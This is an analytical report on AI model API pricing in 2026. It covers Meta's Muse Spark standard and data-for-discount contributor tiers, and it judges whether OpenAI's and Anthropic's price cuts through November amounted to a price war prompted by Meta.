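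Finally, the test was of version 1.2, but Meta's launch price was for 1.1. The two are probably close in size. In its documentation, Meta calls them different checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) and says the newer one performs slightly better. If 1.1 had been much larger, Meta would probably have described 1.2 as a new model.

Together, the hosts' prices make it more likely than not that Meta's standard price covers the cost of serving. They don't show whether it also covers training, which Meta paid for before any host received the weights. A small subsidy remains possible until a host reports its profit on this model or Meta publishes its own costs.

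### Paying with data

Meta introduced the contributor tier with version 1.2, which Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* dates to August 5, 2026. Customers on this tier get a large discount in return for letting Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's replies. Zuckerberg made his claim of "about a quarter" almost a month earlier, and it did not depend on customers letting Meta use their data.

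Meta charges the same contributor rates for version 1.3:

| Price per million tokens | Standard | Contributor | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 | 92% |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | 99% |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | 95% |

The earlier request costs 21 cents at the standard rate and 1.4 cents at the contributor rate. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists web searches at $2.50 per 1,000 on both tiers. Six searches would cost a contributor 1.5 cents, more than all the tokens in the request.

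The contributor tier's price almost certainly doesn't cover the cost of serving. If Meta could answer the request for 1.4 cents or less, its margin on the standard tier would be at least 93%. That is higher than the 85% reported for Anthropic, even though Anthropic charges almost five times as much for the same request on Opus. The hosts would also have had plenty of room to undercut Meta, and none did. The contributor tier is therefore the clearest case of Meta selling below cost in cash terms. Whether to call it a subsidy depends on what the data is worth to Meta.

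Meta limits how much of this discount a customer can use. LiteLLM lists a maximum of 100 requests a minute for contributors, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier. The limit applies to a whole team, so creating more keys doesn't raise it. If a coding agent sends a request every ten seconds, about 16 agents can work at once. A team that sent requests like the one above at the limit all day would save about $28,000. Meta hasn't announced an end date for the discount or promised to keep it.

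The investor Tomasz Tunguz treats the gap between the two tiers as the price Meta puts on data. Tunguz assumes 30 input tokens for every output token, a ratio typical of agents, and averages the prices:

- Standard: (30 × $1.25 + $4.25) ÷ 31 = $1.35 per million tokens
- Contributor: (30 × $0.10 + $0.20) ÷ 31 = $0.10 per million tokens

Before rounding, standard-tier customers pay $1.24 more per million tokens than contributors. A company that uses a billion tokens a day would pay about $492,000 a year on the standard tier and $38,000 as a contributor. Tunguz calls the $454,000 difference a "privacy surcharge".

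The implied value of $1.24 for the data is probably too high for coding agents, because the calculation ignores caching and bills all input at the full rate. If 90% of the input were cached, the average prices would be about 39 cents and 2 cents per million tokens, and the implied value would fall to 37 cents.

The price gap is also not always what Meta gives up. Meta loses the full difference in revenue when a company moves from the standard tier to the contributor tier, but only the cost of the computing, minus the small fee, when a student signs up who would never have paid $1.25. Besides data, Meta may gain paying customers, since a developer who builds a prototype cheaply may later pay the standard rate for the finished product. Meta's documentation presents the tier partly as a way to test and experiment at low cost.

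Even so, the data could easily be worth the discount. Tunguz calculates that an exchange of 3,000 tokens costs Meta about 0.4 cents in lost revenue, while specialist firms charge the equivalent of $5 to $50 for one verified example of expert reasoning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody has checked whether an ordinary exchange is correct or useful. But if only one exchange in a thousand were good enough to train on, each usable example would cost Meta about $3.70, plus the cost of finding it.

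Many companies can't take the offer, however low the price is. A software agency that works for a bank has no right to give Meta the bank's code, and an online shop that uses a model to answer questions would be handing over its customers' messages. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are standards for how a company manages and protects information, and HIPAA is an American law on health records. None of them bans every use of data for training, so Tunguz overstates these rules when he says that they, like enterprise contracts, require suppliers to keep no data and forbid training on it. But a company that has promised its customers confidentiality under these rules would usually need permission before sending the customers' data to this tier.

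The standard tier may not satisfy customers with the strictest data requirements either. Tunguz lists it as having zero data retention, which means the provider stores nothing after answering, but Meta's published promise is only that it does not train its models on standard customers' data. A company whose contracts require immediate deletion would need a separate commitment from Meta.

Some developers can use the contributor tier for public code and early experiments and the standard tier for anything confidential. LiteLLM's sample configuration sets up both, and the model name determines which one a program uses. The names differ only by the word "contributor", so a small mistake in a settings file could give Meta permission to train on a client's private code.

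## Whether the launch began a price war

OpenAI and Anthropic lowered many of their prices in the months after Meta's launch, and journalists were soon writing about a price war. The cuts look more like competition between those two companies, under pressure from cheap Chinese models, than a response to Meta. OpenAI was already considering cuts in June, a month before Muse Spark 1.1 went on sale, because it expected Anthropic to make them. By November, Meta was pricing its new models at its rivals' level.

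### What counts as a price war

In a price war, competitors respond to each other's price cuts by cutting their own prices. Suppose a petrol station takes two cents off a litre. The station across the road takes off three that afternoon, and the first cuts again the next morning. The petrol hasn't changed, and each cut after the first is clearly a response to the other station's.

Prices can fall without a price war. A newcomer may charge low prices while its competitors don't change theirs. A company may replace a model with a better one that costs less to run. AI prices also fall year after year as chips, software and model designs improve.

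Meta entered the market at a low price, but this was not a price cut because it had no earlier API price. The launch would count as the start of a price war only if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of a model already on sale within weeks, and did so because of Meta. Price cuts and their dates are easy to check, but the cause is harder to establish because companies rarely name the competitor they are responding to. The best clues are which models became cheaper, which competitor's prices the new prices match, and whether the cuts were already planned.

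### How the press described the launch

The strongest claim that the launch began a price war is the title of *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The article shows that Muse Spark was cheap per task and quotes Zuckerberg's complaint about rivals' margins, but it concludes only that costs will fall across the industry "if rivals feel forced to defend market share".

The Decoder wrote that the price war was heating up, which assumes it had already started. Its evidence was about pressure on prices in general. Grok 4.5 had come out a day earlier and was the cheapest model near the frontier for only a few hours. The data company Snowflake had found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on coding at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder also cited Coinbase and Lindy, which had reduced their AI spending by switching to Chinese models.

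The Information described Meta and SpaceX as AI laggards going on the offensive. It relied on Zuckerberg's promise of aggressive pricing and Bloomberg's figure of a quarter, and noted that developers had not yet judged whether the new models were as good as claimed. Bonggolto, in Android Authority, used the same figure and asked whether a low price would be enough to disrupt a market where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had many developers.

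These outlets had good evidence that Meta's price was low, but none reported a rival cutting its prices in response. Three of them published within a day of the launch, too early for a rival to have reacted.

### The price war that was expected in June

On June 11, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, including on tokens, because it expected Anthropic to make similar ones. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage. The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*, also from June, said a price war over API tokens was "brewing" and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying costs had become "a huge issue" for businesses. Android Authority's *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* also raised the possibility of a price war and noted that customers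 could switch providers fairly easily.

OpenAI had reasons to act that were unrelated to Meta. Anthropic's coding agent had become popular with developers, and Anthropic had passed OpenAI in valuation for the first time. Both companies were also preparing to go public, so they needed to show investors that they were winning customers.

*The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, June 12, 2026) also used the term "price war" for consumer subscriptions, reporting that Google had cut its cheapest AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. Meta had just introduced its first paid plans, which started at $7.99.

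Developers also had much cheaper options than Meta. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. The earlier sample request, with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, would cost about 2 cents on that model and 21 cents on Muse Spark 1.1.

### Prices after July 9

Most of the prices and dates below come from a timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, by the blogger Max Woolf (2026). The Google and SpaceXAI prices come from a comparison in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), and the Claude Haiku 5.5 price comes from *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (EconoTimes, 2026).

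| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | New model, same price as Opus 4.8 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | Existing model, 80% cut |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | Existing model, 20% cut |
| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | Anthropic cancelled the planned rise to $3 and $15 |
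| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | Existing model, temporary cut of 20% on input and 33% on output |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | New version, 75% cut on cached input only |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | New model, above Sol in OpenAI's range |
| By September 22 | Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | – | $3.75 | Half price until December 31 |
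| By September 22 | Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | – | $6.00 | New version, same price as Grok 4.5 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | New version, 20% below Opus 5, with a 60% cut on cached input |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | New version at half of Sol's temporary price |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | New version, 50% lower on input and 58% on output |
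| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | New version, cached input halved |
| By November 10 | Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | $0.10 | – | $0.50 | New version, 90% below Haiku 4.5 |

All prices are per million tokens. The Haiku price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and the Grok price to prompts of up to 200,000.

Only OpenAI clearly cut the prices of models already on sale, which were Luna, Terra and Sol. Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 5 spared customers a price increase but didn't lower what they paid. Nearly all the other price reductions came with new models.

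Some prices stayed the same or rose. OpenAI's most capable model on general sale cost $5 and $30 in July, but $10 and $50 after Astra arrived in September. Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cost the same as GLM-5.2. Google's rates for the two Gemini models are due to double on January 1, 2027.

DeepSeek, one of the companies putting the most pressure on American prices, raised its own. Franzen lists V4.1 Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output during off-peak hours, rising to $0.30 and $1.20 at peak times. Output cost at least twice as much as it did on the version released in April.

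Meta did not change Muse Spark's price, so its discount depended on its rivals' prices. The table compares the cost of the sample request on launch day and at the end of September.

| Model line | July 9 | September 29 | Muse Spark compared with it on July 9 | Muse Spark compared with it on September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $2.00 | $2.00 | 90% less | 90% less |
| Claude Opus | $1.00 | $0.80 | 79% less | 74% less |
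| OpenAI Sol | $1.10 | $0.40 | 81% less | 48% less |
| Grok | $0.32 | $0.32 | 34% less | 34% less |
| OpenAI Luna | $0.22 | $0.02 | 5% less | About ten times as much |

Zuckerberg's "about a quarter" still held against Opus at the end of September. Against Sol, the saving had fallen to about half.

### Whether OpenAI was answering Meta

OpenAI's price cut to Luna on July 30 is the best evidence that Meta influenced its rivals. The cut came three weeks after Luna and Muse Spark both went on general sale. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a model's launch, so OpenAI moved unusually fast. Luna was also OpenAI's closest equivalent to Muse Spark, with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, and it got the largest cut.

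The size of OpenAI's cut suggests a motive other than undercutting Meta. Luna already cost five cents less than Muse Spark per index task and only a cent more for the sample request. A 10% cut would have made Luna cheaper on that request too, but OpenAI lowered the cost from 22 cents to 4.4 cents, about a fifth of Meta's price.

A cut that large makes more sense as an answer to Chinese models. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart of model quality against cost per task and points out that, at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* names Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Chinese startups as Luna's competition. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expects open models from China and the United States to put pressure on prices. Constellation had also published an article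 about Meta and SpaceXAI squeezing OpenAI and Anthropic, so its analysts saw Meta as a threat, but they did not give Meta as the reason for this cut.

OpenAI credited efficiency. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company reports that its model Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30%:

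1 − 0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 30%

A cost saving of about 30% is enough to explain the 20% cut to Terra but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI also lists improvements without figures, such as better routing of requests, so the full saving may be larger. But if that estimate is about right and Luna still covers its costs, OpenAI's margin on Luna must have been at least 71% before the cut. Most of the reduction would then have come out of that margin, which suggests that OpenAI chose to give up profit per token to win or keep customers. The cut doesn't show which competitor OpenAI had in mind.

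OpenAI also left Sol's price unchanged on July 30, and did not cut it until August 21, six weeks after Meta's launch and four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5. Sol's was the obvious price to cut in reply to Zuckerberg's claim, because Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5, one of the models he most likely meant by "comparable". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new price as promotional and available until at least November 21. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) links the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models, and does not mention Meta.

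Meta may still have added to the pressure to cut prices. Woolf counts Meta and Google among the many companies whose models are good enough to substitute for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a company choosing a new price would look at all of them. But OpenAI probably would have cut its prices that summer even without Meta, since it was considering doing so before Meta announced a price.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

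The case for a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger, because they repeatedly matched or undercut each other's prices. In August, OpenAI set Sol at $4 and $20, 20% below Opus 5. In September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at the same prices as Sol, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol that day at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet 5. With GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, OpenAI halved the cached rate to 5% of the input price, the same ratio as Opus 5.5.

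Woolf calls this a clear tit-for-tat. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, said in *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI. By October 8, *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also described the contest as one between those two companies, with OpenAI gaining ground.

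Some of the matching prices may be coincidence. Companies like round numbers, and two launches on the same day can't each be a reaction to the other. OpenAI also had a different reason to release GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Woolf, who considered GPT-6 Sol a disappointment that OpenAI needed to replace quickly.

Both companies attributed the September prices to lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited better caching and more efficient serving. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the GPT-6 Sol and Luna prices were permanent. Lower costs don't rule out a price war. Efficiency lets a company charge less without losing money, but a company without serious competitors could keep the savings as profit.

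Some coverage counted cheaper new models as price cuts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) cites Opus 5 as an example because Anthropic advertised it as offering frontier intelligence at half the price of Fable 5. Fable customers could save money by switching, but Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, so Opus customers got a better model at the same price.

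The cuts to cached rates got less attention than the headline prices but can matter more to developers running agents. Woolf estimates that the 75% cut on Fable 5.1 lowers the cost of a coding agent by 70% to 75%, but only very long jobs save that much. In the earlier example, the software sends the same 100,000 tokens on each of eight turns. If storing them still costs 1.25 times the input rate, the input bill falls from $1.95 on Fable 5 to $1.43 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 27%. Over 100 turns, it falls from $11.15 to $3.73, a saving of 67%.

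After these cuts, Meta no longer beat OpenAI on input cost for the 100-turn job. In July, that input cost $5.58 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.61 on Muse Spark 1.1. On GPT-6.1 Sol it cost $1.24. Meta's output price was still less than half of OpenAI's, so Muse Spark could remain cheaper for agents that write a lot on each turn.

### What Meta did with its own prices

A company in a price war normally responds when a rival undercuts it. Meta kept the standard price of Muse Spark at $1.25 and $4.25 through versions 1.2 and 1.3, according to Meta's price list for version 1.3 and Franzen's comparison. Version 1.3 came out on September 2, a month after Luna had become far cheaper. But Wang called the price "aggressive" in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*.

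The contributor tier could be a partial response to OpenAI's Luna price cut. Meta introduced it six days after the cut, on August 5, at half of Luna's new input price and a sixth of its output price. But the tier was available only with a new version of Muse Spark, and six days is a short time to design such a scheme, so Meta may well have been planning it before OpenAI acted.

Meta launched Muse Wonder on October 12. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Meta's price as $4 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. These prices match those of Opus 5.5, released three weeks earlier. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), a page of AI-written news summaries, describes the price as in line with both GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5. This is true only of Opus 5.5, since Wonder costs twice as much as GPT-6 Sol for both input and output.

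Wonder's price suggests that the 75% discount belonged to a mid-level model. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, Artificial Analysis gave Wonder a score of 52 on its revised index:

| Model | Index score, October 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $10 | $50 |
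| Muse Wonder | 52 | $4 | $20 |

Wonder cost 60% less than Fable 5.1 and Astra and scored only a point lower, which would have been impressive in July. But by October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was available at the same discount and scored higher than all three. Woolf also found GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost half as much as Wonder, comparable to Astra in use.

Wonder's price also reflects the cuts that rivals had made at the top of the market since July. Meta entered after those cuts and chose not to undercut the new prices. Kanchwala also reports that a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56. Meta offered it only to subscribers of its coding tool, reportedly from $50 a month, so developers could not buy it by the token.

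At the bottom of the market, Meta launched Muse Ember on November 9 for simple, repeated agent tasks. It costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on requests of up to 200,000 input tokens. EconoTimes notes that these prices match those of GPT-6 Luna, and of Claude Haiku 5.5 on short prompts. OpenAI had set those prices seven weeks earlier, so Meta was following OpenAI in this case.

Ember triples its rates for an entire request if the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. A request with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs 3 cents, and adding 1,000 input tokens raises that to 9 cents. A developer whose long conversation passes the limit will pay three times as much for the same work.

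Ember may still be cheaper than its rivals in practice. In Meta's chart of Artificial Analysis data, Ember scored 35.8 on the index at $0.136 per task. Haiku 5.5 scored 36.2 at $0.411, so Ember cost 67% less for almost the same result, even though their basic token prices were equal. Luna cost slightly more than Ember, at $0.152, and scored only 27.8. Haiku did better on a coding benchmark, with 34.9% to Ember's 27.2%. Ember comes closer than Wonder to repeating Meta's July offer, but its advantage comes from cost per task.

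### The general fall in AI prices

AI prices can fall without a price war. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

At a 13-fold annual decline, the cost of the same performance falls by about 19% a month and reaches a quarter of its starting level in six and a half months. Meta's discount was therefore about as large as the usual fall in prices over half a year. A developer who stayed with OpenAI or Anthropic and moved to cheaper models as they appeared could expect a similar saving by early 2027, even if neither company cut prices in response to Meta.

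The trend explains some of the autumn's prices better than others. Over three weeks, it would lower costs by about 14%, which is close to the 20% cut on Terra but far from the 80% cut on Luna. Between July 9 and September 29, it would lower them by about 44%. The price of the sample request on Sol fell by 64% over that period, and the new version was also better, so OpenAI's prices fell faster than the trend. The price of Opus fell by only 20%, but Opus 5.5 was much stronger than Opus 4.8, so the cost of a given level of performance fell by more.

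These comparisons are rough because the cost of reaching a score also depends on how many tokens a model uses, which list prices don't reflect. Part of the historical price decline also came from companies undercutting one another, and the average doesn't show how much.

Woolf cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many companies' models, on what those developers paid. By October, the average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level, but total spending had risen. Some of that fall may come from developers choosing cheaper models rather than from lower prices on the models they already used. Because the figures start in April, they also can't isolate what happened after July 9.

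### What rivals said and what customers did

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly on Meta's price. When OpenAI announced the July cuts, it compared Luna with Anthropic's Fable 5 and did not mention Meta. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, came closest to a general answer to cheap competitors when she wrote, in a post quoted by Constellation Research, that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake" and should measure the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and supervision. That argument would apply to DeepSeek as much as to Muse Spark, and OpenAI was lowering its token prices at the same time.

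There is better evidence of customers moving to Chinese models than to Meta. Coinbase and Lindy are two examples, and Ars Technica reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek were gaining users from Silicon Valley to Europe as companies tried to control their AI bills. Meta's evidence is about its existing customers. Wang told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen the contributor tier, but did not say how many coders there were or what they had used before.

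It is also unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic was reacting to a large loss of customers to Meta, whose API revenue in the third quarter was probably well below $100 million. Even if it had reached that amount, and every customer had previously paid Anthropic four times as much for the same work, Anthropic would have lost $400 million in revenue, about 2% of what it would otherwise have earned that quarter. Meta's small sales don't rule out a response, because a company can also cut prices when it fears future losses.

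The chief executive of Replit, a coding company, had praised Muse Spark for Meta, and its president, Michele Catasta, called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter" in OpenAI's July announcement. Replit was evidently willing to work with both suppliers, so its praise for Muse Spark is not evidence that it moved work away from OpenAI.
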